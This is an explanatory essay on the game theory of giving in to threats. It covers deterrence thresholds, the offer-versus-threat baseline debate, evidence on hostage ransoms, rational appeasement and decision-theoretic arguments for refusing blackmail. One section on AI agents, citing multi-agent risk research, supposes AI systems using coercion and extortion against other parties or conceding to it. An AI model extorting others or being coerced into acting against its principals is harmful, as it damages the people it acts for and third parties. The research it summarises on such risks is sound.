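# Giving in to threats: how avoiding conflict by conceding can invite extortion

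## What a threat is and when it pays to make one

A threat is an announcement by one party, the threatener, that it will harm another, the target, unless the target meets a demand. Carrying out the threat usually harms the threatener too. Kidnappers threaten to kill a hostage unless the family pays. States threaten sanctions or invasion unless a neighbour changes its behaviour, and criminals who have encrypted a company's files threaten to leave them encrypted. Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg wrote well-known analyses of coercion by threat in the 1960s. Game theorists, philosophers and, more recently, AI researchers have continued to debate how a target should respond.

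The simplest response to a threat is to concede to the demand. An agent that always concedes never has a threat carried out against it, since a threatener who has been paid usually has no reason to do the harm. But anyone who learns of this policy can profit by threatening the agent, and can profit more by demanding more, so the policy may lead to more threats and larger demands. How serious this problem is depends on when making a threat is profitable.

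### Alice and Bob

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values money linearly, so a sure $500 is as good to them as an even chance of $1,000. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob owns but costs her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he pays her $1,000.

The moves come in this order:

1. Alice decides whether to make a threat and how much to demand.
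2. Bob concedes or refuses.
3. If Bob refuses, Alice presses the button or backs down.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob concedes | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If Bob is sure that Alice will press the button, he should pay, because he will keep $9,000 instead of ending up with nothing. He should also pay if he only thinks the chance that she will press it is above one in ten, because refusing then costs him, on average, more than the $1,000 she demands: $10,000 times the probability that she presses.

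At the last step, after Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gets her nothing. If she cares only about money and nobody else is watching, she will back down, and if Bob foresees this, he will ignore her. Her threat therefore works only if Bob has reason to think she has bound herself to press the button, even though she would later prefer not to. This is the problem of commitment. For now, we assume that she has bound herself.

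### The deterrence threshold

Suppose Bob concedes with probability *q*. Alice demands *D* dollars, and carrying out the threat costs her *c* dollars, which is her execution cost. If she threatens Bob, she gains *D* with probability *q* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *q*. Her expected gain is

*qD* − (1 − *q*)*c*.

If she leaves Bob alone she gains nothing and loses nothing. Threatening him therefore pays only if *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*, which rearranges to

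*q* > *c* / (*D* + *c*).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, the probability of concession above which making a threat pays. With a demand of $1,000 and an execution cost of $500, the threshold is 500/1,500, or one third. If Bob gives in less than a third of the time, Alice expects to lose money by threatening him.

| Bob concedes | Alice's expected gain from threatening | Does she threaten? | Chance that she destroys Bob's money | Bob's expected loss |
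|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | −$500 | no | 0% | $0 |
| 30% of the time | −$50 | no | 0% | $0 |
| 50% of the time | $250 | yes | 50% | $5,500 |
| 90% of the time | $850 | yes | 10% | $1,900 |
| always | $1,000 | yes | 0% | $1,000 |

At both ends of this table, where Bob always pays or never pays, Alice carries out no threats, but Bob keeps his money only if he never pays. His expected losses are highest in between. Just above the threshold where threatening becomes worthwhile for Alice, Bob refuses nearly two times in three and expects to lose almost $7,000. Refusing a little more often can therefore leave Bob worse off than always paying. If he goes from always paying to paying half the time, his expected loss rises from $1,000 to $5,500.

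The harm to Bob appears nowhere in the formula. Alice could destroy $2,000 of his money or $10,000, and the threshold would still be one third. The size of the harm matters because it changes how likely Bob is to concede. Baumann lists three rough conditions under which extortion works well, and they fit this division:

- The threatener can gain much more than they can lose. Alice stands to gain $1,000 and to lose $500, a ratio of two. This condition is the threshold in another form, since a ratio of *r* gives a threshold of 1/(1 + *r*).
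- The target has little to gain by refusing, compared with what they could lose. If Alice is bluffing, refusal saves Bob $1,000 relative to conceding; if she is not, it costs him $9,000.
- The threat hurts the target much more than the threatener. Alice's button destroys twenty dollars of Bob's for every dollar of hers.

A larger demand lowers the threshold for a profitable threat, because one success covers the losses from more failures. At $4,500, Alice needs Bob to concede only one time in ten, while at $250 she needs two times in three. But most targets become less willing to pay as the demand rises, which limits how much a threatener can sensibly ask for. This limit disappears if the target always concedes. If Bob pays whenever paying is better than losing everything, he will pay even when Alice demands $9,999.

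Raising the execution cost has the opposite effect. Baumann gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's, and supposes he is certain to press it if she presses hers. This is equivalent to a game in which Bob has no button and pressing Alice's button costs her $2,500. The threshold rises from one third to five sevenths, about 71%.

### What the threshold takes for granted

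The calculation assumes that Alice always presses the button when Bob refuses. If she does so only one time in five, her expected cost of a refusal falls from $500 to $100, and the threshold falls to 100/1,100, or about 9%. A threat can work without being very believable when the harm is large compared with the demand. Bob has reason to pay even if he knows exactly how often Alice bluffs, because a one-in-five chance of losing $10,000 is worse for him than a certain loss of $1,000.

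It also assumes that Alice knows *q*. In practice, her choice depends on her estimate of *q*, and a firm policy of refusal does not deter someone who has never heard of it or does not believe it. An undeterred threatener is someone who makes threats regardless of the target's policy. Refusing such a person brings on the harm that refusal was supposed to prevent, so the best policy depends heavily on how common undeterred threateners are.

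A further assumption is that making a threat costs nothing. Baumann assumes this for simplicity, but notes that a threatener may have to spend time preparing or may damage their reputation. If making the threat costs Alice *k* dollars whether or not Bob pays, the threshold becomes (*c* + *k*)/(*D* + *c*), so a preparation cost of $250 raises it from one third to one half. Baumann adds that such costs could also lead threateners to make larger threats and demands, so that the effort is worthwhile.

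Finally, the game happens once, with no observers. Observers would change the payoffs for both players. If others learn that Bob paid, they may threaten him too, and then conceding costs him more than $1,000. If others learn that Alice pressed the button, they may refuse to trade with her, or they may think her ruthless and find her next threat easier to believe. Baumann expects reputation to hurt the threatener in most cases but calls this "far from clear", and gives the mafia and school bullies as examples of people who may gain standing by following through. If Alice values the gain in standing at more than $500, her true execution cost is negative, and threatening is profitable for her however rarely Bob concedes.

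### Extortion, trade and the default

Alice's demand looks a little like a price. Compared with the outcome where she presses the button, Bob's payment leaves both of them better off, Alice by $1,500 and Bob by $9,000. Baumann points out that bargaining over gains from trade has the same payoff structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* analyses a conditional threat as a claim that one party will bring about some consequence if and only if the other does a certain thing, and ordinary offers also have this form. A robber in an alley and a drug company with a life-saving medicine could both propose "your money or your life."

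What separates the cases is the starting point. Kiener, in *Coercion*, puts it briefly: a threat proposes to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer proposes to make them better off if they do. Both comparisons need a baseline, a situation relative to which the person is worse or better off. Baumann calls it the default option and suggests, as one possible definition, what each party would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility. With that default in hand, the main terms are these:

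- Extortion uses a threat to make the target worse off than if the threatener had left it alone. Bob had $10,000 before Alice spoke. He now ends up with $9,000 or, if he refuses and she follows through, with nothing.
- Trade leaves both parties better off than the default. If Alice offers to mend Bob's roof for $1,000 and he declines, he still has his $10,000 and his leaking roof.
- Retaliation is harm that one party does in response to another's harmful or uncooperative act, often at a cost to both. Bob retaliates if he presses his own button after Alice has pressed hers.
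- A deterrent threat announces retaliation in advance. If Bob tells Alice that he will answer her button with his, she can avoid all harm by leaving him alone, which is the default anyway.

In *extortion and trade negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong sets out conditions for extortion on a game tree with the same moves as Baumann's example. The threatener must like the target's surrender best, and must prefer both the default and backing down to carrying out the threat. The target must prefer the default to surrender. These conditions describe a threat, and Armstrong observes that ordinary negotiation is full of them, since every offer implies that the bidder may walk away. A threat becomes extortion when carrying it out would also leave the target worse off than the default. Alice's button would do this, whereas a buyer who walks away leaves the seller where the seller began. Armstrong adds that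 victims of extortion would much prefer that the extorter had no power to make credible threats, which is hardly true of sellers and their customers.

In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong again uses the default point to distinguish extortion from brinkmanship. In brinkmanship, one party threatens to wreck a deal and hurt the other side unless it gets something it wants.

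This works as long as everyone agrees on the default, but often they do not. A law that fines people who fail to help in an emergency is one example. Baumann observes that if a pure egoist would by default walk past a drowning stranger, the law threatens the egoist with harm for doing what they would have done anyway, which is technically extortion. Most people would say instead that the passer-by ought to help, and that the fine punishes a failure to do so.

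*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, an online discussion of the same problem, includes the example of a bystander who will pull a child out of a pond only for $1,000. The bystander is selling a service if the default is that strangers leave one another alone, but is an extortionist if the default is that people rescue drowning children.

The baseline for judging a proposal can be what people expect to happen or what ought to happen. The philosopher Robert Nozick showed in 1969 that this choice can determine whether a proposal is an offer or a threat. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the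 proposal counts as a threat.

But preferences don't work well as a general baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a power company that cuts off customers who don't pay their bills. The customers would prefer free electricity, so if preferences always set the baseline, the company would be coercing them. In *Coercion* (1987), still the standard treatment, Alan Wertheimer instead asks whether the proposal would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often depends on whether it would violate their rights. On that view, the emergency fine is not a threat if the passer-by has a duty to help. Other philosophers reject moral baselines altogether. Kiener reports their argument that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman just as a robber would, even though the officer's threat is legitimate.

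Baumann offers a practical answer, suggesting that people condemn extortion and tolerate retaliation because the average person loses from a world with extortion and may well gain from one in which wrongdoers expect punishment. The emergency fine fits this explanation, since anyone might one day need rescuing. This seems a good account of why societies accept some threats and not others. It helps less during a quarrel, because each side can usually describe a default that makes the other the aggressor. In Armstrong's telling of the Cuban missile crisis, the American default was that Cuba had no nuclear missiles, while the Soviet default was that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. In a pay dispute, the union's default is the company's long-standing wage and the management's default is a profitable company.

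The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to refuse extortion but still trade. If the union and the management both follow that rule, and each regards the other's demand as extortion, both will refuse and a strike becomes likely. Armstrong thinks settling on some default matters more than choosing exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations once they know the default. The case of Alice and Bob avoids this difficulty because Bob keeps his $10,000 whether the default is what would normally happen or what ought to happen.

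### Why designers of AI agents face the question

People increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents, and those agents will meet others with different goals. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial version of the example. Bob has delegated some business decisions to an AI agent, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he withdraws from the local market. She has no other reason to run the advertisements. If the agent refuses and she follows through, she will have wasted $100 only to hurt Bob. Unless somebody decides in advance how the agent will respond to such threats, its response will depend on accidents of training.

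Researchers studied this problem before capable agents of this kind existed. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) set out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk on preventing disastrous failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. Clifton counted both extortion and the execution of extortionate threats among these failures. He treated carrying out a threat as wasteful in the way war is, because the target suffers and the threatener spends resources doing the harm and sometimes risks retaliation or legal action. Clifton also predicted that AI would change how well parties can make binding commitments and model one another.

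In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list coercion and extortion, alongside military escalation and the overuse of shared resources, as ways AI agents could come into conflict. They want designers to prevent AI systems both from using coercive tactics and from being susceptible to them. An agent that always concedes is susceptible, even if its record looks peaceful. They define conflict as any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for the other, which includes Alice pressing the button but not Bob paying her.

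They warn that if AI makes cyberattacks easier without improving defences to match, this kind of coercion could become cheaper and more widespread. In the formula for the deterrence threshold, a lower execution cost means that threats are worth making against targets who concede less often. They also point out that one can run the same AI agent many times on different inputs to see what it will do. It is a strong assumption that Alice knows Bob's probability of conceding when both are human, but it may be close to the truth if Bob's agent is a program that Alice can test a thousand times before she makes her demand.

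Designers also cannot solve the problem simply by denying agents the ability to make commitments. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent can use commitments to make threats but also to defend itself against them, as a government does when it refuses to negotiate with terrorists. The government may lose some hostages whom a ransom would have freed, in the hope that its reputation will save more people later.

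## The case for giving in

Once Alice has bound herself to press the button unless Bob pays, and has told him so, he loses $1,000 by paying or $10,000 by refusing. Paying therefore saves him $9,000. It also keeps their combined wealth at $20,000, because his $1,000 goes to Alice, whereas pressing the button would destroy $10,500. Anyone who cares about the total should want Bob to pay, at least if they ignore what people spend on preparing threats in the hope of a payment.

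Even if Alice would never have threatened Bob had she known he would refuse, as critics of giving in argue, some threateners would not be deterred, and they make refusal expensive. Imagine a thousand people in Bob's position who all follow the same policy. If they always pay and 100 of them receive threats, they lose $100,000 in total. If they always refuse and ten undeterred threateners carry out their threats, they lose the same amount. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if it prevents more than 90% of the threats. With a demand of *D* and a harm of *H*, it has to prevent more than a fraction 1 − *D*/*H* of them. If half the remaining threateners are bluffing, the figure for Bob falls to 80%, which is still a large share for a reputation for refusing to deter.

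This percentage rises with the harm. If the demand is still $1,000 but Bob would lose something he values at $10 million, refusing has to prevent more than 99.99% of threats to be better than paying. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that Alice will carry out her threat means that refusing costs him $10,000 on average, as much as ten payments.

Refusing achieves less when threats rarely recur, since there are few future threats to prevent, and when threateners don't choose targets based on their policy on conceding. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an opinion essay from the University of Wollongong, argues that kidnappers seize whoever is within reach. If so, a government that refuses to pay sacrifices its hostages for very little deterrence. Brandt, George and Sandler disagree in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016), where they found that concessions encouraged more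 kidnappings.

### What happens to the hostages

Concessions seem to help the people already in captivity, whatever their effect on later kidnappings. The psychologist Marc Mertes analysed data on terrorist hostage-takings from recent decades for his doctoral thesis, *Advancing the knowledge of the terrorist hostage dilemma* (2022). He found that when the authorities met even part of the captors' demands, fewer hostages became casualties and a safe release was more likely.

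Authorities don't choose at random when to concede, though. If they concede mainly to captors who seem open to bargaining, some of those hostages would have survived anyway, so concessions look more effective in the records than they are. If they concede mainly when a killing seems imminent, concessions look less effective than they are.

Comparisons between countries suggest the same benefit. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a study by the American think tank New America, found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union, where several governments pay ransoms, but only 33% of British hostages and 25% of Americans, whose governments refuse to pay. Captors murdered 90 Western hostages between 2001 and 2016, of whom 41 were American, although PBS reports that Americans made up just under a fifth of the cases in the study.

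This is weaker evidence than it looks. Jihadist groups may have had political reasons to kill Americans and Britons, whatever anyone offered to pay. The countries also differ in their alternatives to paying. The study's lead author, Christopher Mellon, told PBS that paying countries such as Germany and Spain lack the military capacity to attempt a rescue. Still, the gap between 81% and 25% is large, and the ransoms probably explain at least part of it.

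Many people overlook that conceding can help save the hostages when they think about ransoms. Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024), in *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*, asked 301 Americans to explain their views on the policy. Ninety-four mentioned deterrence and only 25 mentioned saving the hostages, while 126 wanted the government to decide case by case. In a follow-up experiment with 417 people, support for never conceding averaged 5.50 on a seven-point scale among those given no extra information and 4.46 among those who read that concessions make a safe release more likely. Reading that concessions encourage more kidnappings made almost no difference (5.46), presumably because people had already thought of that.

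Governments that have promised not to give in also find it hard to refuse once captors hold one of their own citizens. In 2013 the G8 countries pledged not to pay ransoms to terrorists. Mertes and colleagues recount that Germany, France and Italy paid millions soon afterwards, and that in 2014 the United States agreed to free five Taliban prisoners in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl.

In *To Negotiate or Not to Negotiate, That is the Question*, Steinberg (2015) concludes from a formal model that a strict non-negotiation policy never lowers a government's costs. The model is a sequential game between a government and a group that wants political change and may turn to terrorism. The government's costs build up faster than the group's, so democracies are more likely to want to end the game early, while other governments may be better placed to wait. Democracies also become more likely to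 strike first if they cannot negotiate or can do so only at a high cost.

This result comes from comparing a ban on negotiation with keeping negotiation as one option among several, so it supports flexibility rather than a policy of always conceding. The assumptions also leave out much of what refusal is supposed to achieve. The group has a political aim from the start, and the government faces only that group, so no potential kidnappers are watching to see whether kidnapping wins concessions.

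### Conceding to one challenger to deter another

Those onlookers are central to the usual argument against concessions. Game theorists study it through the chain-store paradox, which Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A monopolist with shops in several towns threatens a price war against any competitor who opens nearby. Selten showed that the threat isn't credible if the number of towns is finite and everyone knows the monopolist's payoffs. In 1982 two pairs of economists, Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, showed that this changes if there is even a small chance that the monopolist enjoys price wars. A monopolist who doesn't enjoy them may then fight the first competitors anyway to deter the rest, because conceding once would reveal that it doesn't enjoy price wars.

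The political scientist Daniel Treisman, in *Rational Appeasement* (2004), argues that this reasoning ignores the resources that fighting uses up. He defines appeasement as unilateral concessions made in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict. In his model, a central state collects a payment *t* from each of two local powers. The state is either strong or weak, and only the state knows which. The local powers believe it is strong with probability π.

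1. The first local power pays or challenges. If it challenges, the state either concedes, giving up the payment, or fights.
2. A fight costs each side *k*. A strong state also wins the payment *t*, and a weak state wins nothing.
3. The second local power sees what happened and faces the same choice.
4. If a strong state has already fought once, winning a second fight brings it only *t*/α, where α is greater than 1 and measures how much the first fight weakened it.

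Suppose the payment is 15, a fight costs 10, the state has a three-quarters chance of being strong, and one fight halves what the state can win in the next one. The table shows the state's total gain from both local powers, with and without that reduction.

| The state's response to the first challenge | Fighting does not weaken it | Fighting halves its next winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state fights | 20 | 5 |
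| Strong state concedes | 5 | 15 |
| Weak state fights | 5 | −10 |
| Weak state concedes | 0 | 15 |

When fighting doesn't weaken the state, the standard argument holds. Both types of state fight the first challenger, so the second local power cannot tell which type it faces and pays up to be safe. A state that conceded would look weak and face a second challenge.

The right-hand column reverses this. A strong state that has already fought would win only 7.5 from a second fight that costs 10, so it would not fight again. The second local power can work this out, so it challenges. But a strong state that concedes the first time still has the strength to win 15 at a cost of 10. Since a strong state would have conceded too, the second local power learns nothing about the state from the concession. It must choose between paying 15 and taking a three-in-four chance of losing 25, so it pays.

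In general, conceding first and deterring second is an equilibrium when

*k* ≤ *t* ≤ min[2α*k*, *k*π/(1 − π)].

The payment must be worth at least the cost of a fight, or even a fresh, strong state would not defend it. It must also be below 2α*k*, or a strong state would rather fight both challengers, and below *k*π/(1 − π), or the second local power would risk a challenge. Together these conditions require π to be at least one half, so the state needs a fairly good reputation before it concedes. When α is greater than 2π, as in the example, fighting the first challenger cannot fully deter the second.

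One consequence is that observers learn less about a state's resolve from a concession when fighting would have brought very heavy losses. Treisman argues that by the time losses in Vietnam had grown so heavy, even a highly resolute government would have withdrawn, so observers would have learned little from a withdrawal. Another consequence is that a state expecting aggressive challengers later has more reason to concede now, because it will need its strength then.

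Treisman illustrates the model with two empires. Between 1895 and 1902, Britain gave way to the United States over the Venezuelan border, a Central American canal and the Alaskan border. The Boer War tied down 300,000 British troops at its height, and the government worried more about France and Russia than about the United States. When French and British forces met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down, although on the standard view Britain's retreat over Venezuela in 1895–96 should have encouraged France.

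Spain did the opposite after 1618, when its ministers set out to defend its reputation everywhere. An intervention in Italy diverted money from the war against the Dutch, and funding for Spanish forces in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch attacked more and captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628. By 1640 Spain could not prevent revolts in Catalonia and Portugal.

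Treisman offers these cases as illustrations rather than tests, which seems right, because two empires chosen because they fit the model cannot show how often conceding works. He also admits that both fighting and conceding are equilibria over a range of stakes, so the theory could fit almost any behaviour.

Even if we accept the model, it doesn't justify Bob in always paying. The first challenger challenges the state because it expects a concession. The state benefits from conceding only because it is ready to fight the second challenger, and a state that would concede to everybody would gain nothing. If fights take few resources, the state can fight several and has less reason to concede. Treisman also agrees with other theorists that conceding is never rational if the challenger means to destroy its opponent in a single round.

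A target may also concede to gain time. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, an article on British policy in the 1930s, defines appeasement as sustained concessions aimed at avoiding war "at least in the short term". Treisman reports that Neville Chamberlain, later the prime minister most closely associated with appeasing Hitler, proposed in 1934 to cut spending on imperial defence and build an air force capable of deterring Germany. Delay can be worth a concession if the target will be better able to refuse later, but not if the threatener gains strength faster.

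### Rising demands

A target who always concedes has no later refusal to prepare for, so the threatener decides how much to demand. In Thucydides' account, Pericles warned the Athenians that if they gave in to Sparta's ultimatum, they would at once face "some greater demand". Machiavelli wrote that people who yield to a threat to avoid war often get the war anyway, because the other side goes on to extort more. He added that this holds when you have one enemy, but that if you have several, it is wiser to buy one of them off. Treisman thinks later writers neglected this passage.

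If Bob always pays, Alice has no reason to stop at $1,000. If she demands $9,000, the thousand people in Bob's position lose almost as much by paying as they would if she carried out the threat. Refusing is then the better policy if it prevents more than 10% of threats, compared with more than 90% when the demand was $1,000. Much of the case for conceding therefore depends on demands staying small, but always conceding gives threateners a reason to raise them.

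Alice can also ask again. After Bob has paid her $1,000 he still has $9,000, and her button still works. If she is certain to press it and each later demand is also $1,000, paying is better than refusing only if he expects fewer than nine further demands. If there is only a one-in-four chance that she would press it, refusing costs him $2,500 on average, and two further demands are enough to make paying the worse choice. (This assumes that a refusal ends the matter, one way or the other.)

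A threatener who wins a concession does not always demand more. Treisman cites work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer showing that concessions can reduce aggression if the aggressor wants less aggression as it grows richer. He also cites Stephen Rock's study of appeasement, which found no evidence that British concessions on one matter led the United States to make harsher demands on another. But the United States had no reason to think Britain would concede everything, so we can learn little from this case about a target who would.

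Money from one threat can also pay for the next. Bob's $1,000 would cover the cost of pressing the button twice. Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022) describes how ransoms help armed groups hold territory, pay their members and take more hostages. Its example is al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb, which some argue gained greatly from the millions of euros that France, Germany and Spain paid to free their citizens. How much this matters depends on the group's other income. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* found that ransoms were a relatively small part of the funding of ISIS, which could probably have carried on without them.

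One argument for conceding is that Alice cannot collect more than Bob can hand over. If $8,000 of his wealth is in a house he can't sell quickly, she may have to settle for the $2,000 in his bank account. This limit protects him as long as she knows about it and nobody else, such as a relative or an insurer, will pay the difference. She can still return when he has saved more. The limit stops threats altogether only when it is lower than the cost of making one. If preparing the threat costs her $250 and Bob can never pay more than $200, she loses money even if he always pays.

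Haggling can also lower the price, and Mertes's finding about partial concessions suggests that captors sometimes accept less than they ask. But the price may not fall very far. Without a deal, Bob loses $10,000 and Alice loses $500. If they split the benefit of a deal equally, he pays her $4,750, which is well short of everything he owns but nearly five times the original demand. Haggling also requires that Alice has not committed to a fixed price and that she thinks Bob might walk away. If she knows he will accept any price short of ruin, she has no reason to lower hers, so a target who always concedes cannot haggle successfully.

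Secrecy could limit the damage by keeping other threateners from learning that a target gives in, and governments do try it. In 1985, hijackers of TWA flight 847 demanded the release of 766 Lebanese prisoners held in Israel. According to War on the Rocks, Israel released a little under half of the prisoners three days after the American hostages went free, and American and Israeli officials denied any connection. PRI (2014) describes a ransom that its payers disguised as aid to Mali. Suitcases of cash went to the country's president, who gave the money to couriers, who took it to the captors.

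Arrangements like these can hide a payment from voters and perhaps from criminals with no links to the captors. They work best when each threatener acts alone and never comes back. Critics told PRI that terrorists already know which European governments pay ransoms. Secrecy also offers no protection against the group that received the money, since it knows how much its last threat brought in.

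## The case for never giving in and for punishing threats

Someone who collected $1,000 from Bob last year will expect to collect from him again. Defenders of refusal therefore want Bob to choose one policy for all the threats he might face, and to judge it by how much he loses overall. Bob loses less by paying once Alice has committed to pressing the button if he refuses, but a policy of paying also affects how many people threaten him. If Bob never concedes, anyone who knows this and wants only his money will leave him alone.

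### How many undeterred threateners are too many

Some people will threaten Bob even if he always refuses. In the earlier comparison, where 100 people would threaten a target who always paid, Bob loses less by refusing if fewer than ten of them would still threaten him. In general, the break-even share of undeterred threateners is *D*/*H*, the demand divided by the harm.

A reputation for paying may attract more threateners, which is a reason to refuse. If 200 people would threaten a target who always pays, paying them all costs $200,000. Refusing costs less as long as no more than 19 people would still threaten a target who always refuses. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes an extreme case, a "threat auction", in which several threateners outbid one another with ever larger threats against the same person. The target cannot pay them all, so some may carry out their threats whatever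 the target does. Baumann tentatively expects such auctions to work badly for the threateners, because a target who faces many threats has more reason to refuse them all.

Some threateners are undeterred only because they have misjudged the target. Suppose each potential threatener guesses Bob's policy wrongly with probability *e*, and threatens him only if she expects him to pay. If he always pays, he loses *D* with probability 1 − *e*. If he always refuses, he loses *H* with probability *e*. Refusing is better when

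*e* < *D* / (*D* + *H*).

For Bob this is one in eleven, so refusing is the better policy if threateners judge him correctly at least 91% of the time. If he stood to lose $1 million instead of $10,000, they would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

By these calculations, whether to refuse depends on the circumstances, and Baumann treats ransoms the same way. He thinks the United States is right not to pay them, because other groups are watching and American prestige is at stake. But he denies that this is a matter of principle, and suggests that countries that care less about their prestige may have less reason to refuse.

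### Refusal as a public good

Alice often cannot tell in advance who will pay. Suppose she picks targets at random from a thousand people like Bob, each of whom always pays or always refuses. If 330 of them pay, she loses an average of $5 per threat. If 340 pay, she gains an average of $10. The ten people who switch to paying make it profitable to threaten the whole group, including the 660 who refuse and may now lose everything.

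Refusal is therefore a public good, because it protects even people who contribute nothing to it. This tempts each target to let others refuse. Suppose one payment encourages 20 further threats, spread evenly over the thousand people, and each threat costs its target $1,000. The payer saves $9,000 and expects to lose $20 from the extra threats, but the thousand people together lose $20,000.

Baumann describes efforts to make all extortion harder as a public goods game. Most agents should want these efforts to succeed, since extortion destroys more value than it creates, but each would prefer someone else to do the work. He expects those most vulnerable to threats to contribute most, while an agent confident that it will always be the threatener has no reason to contribute.

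A government that refuses to pay ransoms may lose its own citizens, while other governments share in any deterrence. The G8 countries tried to solve this problem by pledging not to pay, but Baumann notes that only the United States and Britain kept the pledge.

If threateners can tell who gives in, a person who refuses keeps more of the benefit of refusing. Alice would threaten only the people she expects to give in. Refusal might then only shift threats to neighbours who concede. A kidnapper who can check a hostage's passport is closer to this case than one who seizes whoever is within reach.

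The same problem arises inside political parties. In Astral Codex Ten's *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, Scott Alexander discusses voters who backed Donald Trump over Kamala Harris to protest the Biden administration's support for Israel, although they knew Trump supported Israel even more. They hoped Democrats would work harder for their votes next time. Alexander argues that if Harris rewarded one group for turning against her, every other interest group would do the same, each gaining at the expense of the rest of the coalition.

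Free-riding can also work against a threatener. Baumann imagines that Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If she threatens all ten at once, each may hold back, hoping the others will pay enough to satisfy her. Each also has less reason to pay because the harm may still follow if somebody else refuses. But if Alice can threaten the ten separately, and they don't help one another, being split up probably makes them easier to extort.

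### Predictors and rocks

Some decision theorists go further and argue that Bob should refuse even when a credible threat has already arrived and nobody else will ever learn what he did. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example they call Mechanical Blackmail:

1. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her target $1 million if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it.
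2. She predicts whether the target would pay. She runs the program only if she expects payment.
3. If she runs it, the target receives a letter and decides whether to pay.

Causal decision theory, the standard view among many philosophers, recommends the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Refusing to pay cannot change the fact that the letter was sent, so a target who follows this theory pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1 million. The blackmailer sends the letter because he or she foresees this payment.

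An agent following functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's alternative, treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and picks the output that would lead to the best results. The blackmailer's prediction also depends on that output. If the output is to refuse when a letter arrives, a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends one. The agent therefore refuses, and would do so even after receiving a letter.

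But the theory recommends refusing only if the blackmailer rarely makes the mistake of expecting a refuser to pay. If this happens 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses. At 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so the agent would pay. (The paper prints the higher rate as 0.011%, evidently a slip.) The break-even rate of 0.1% is again the demand divided by the harm.

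Yudkowsky makes the argument more generally in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, where he compares the target of a threat with a rock. A rock cannot respond to threats, so nobody gains by threatening it. A rational agent can easily copy a rock, so it should do at least as well as one, except against someone who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. An agent that does worse than a rock because it responds to threats should stop responding to them.

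Yudkowsky's example is the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in Stuart Armstrong's earlier version, *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Yudkowsky adds a third option, Nuke, which leaves both players with −100 if either chooses it. The players can read each other's source code or have a record of doing what they say.

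One player can now threaten to choose Nuke unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect in either case where the threat works. The best approach depends on the target:

| Target | Threatener's best approach | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects, like a rock | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Concedes to threats | Threaten, then defect | 5 | 0 |
| Ignores threats but accepts fair deals | Agree to cooperate | 3 | 3 |

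A target who concedes to threats does worse than the rock, while one who responds only to offers of trade does better than it. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade but not to threats. He adds that both sides of a trade want the negotiation to happen and will help it along, whereas a target of extortion would rather it never started.

Compared with mutual defection, the threatener gains 4 if the target concedes and loses 101 if it has to carry out the threat. The threat is also, therefore, worth making only if the chance of concession is above 101/105, or about 96%, which is the deterrence threshold. A few rocks (targets that never concede) would be enough to deter a threatener who cannot tell targets apart and thinks only about the current game.

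A threatener who plays many games might still attack a rock. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) points out that nuking an occasional rock could convince other victims that refusal won't save them. With the payoffs above, nuking one rock is worthwhile if it keeps at least 26 other victims giving in who would otherwise have stopped. This objection seems right, but it depends on many victims still being frightened enough to give in. If nearly everybody refuses, the threatener has little to gain by attacking those who refuse.

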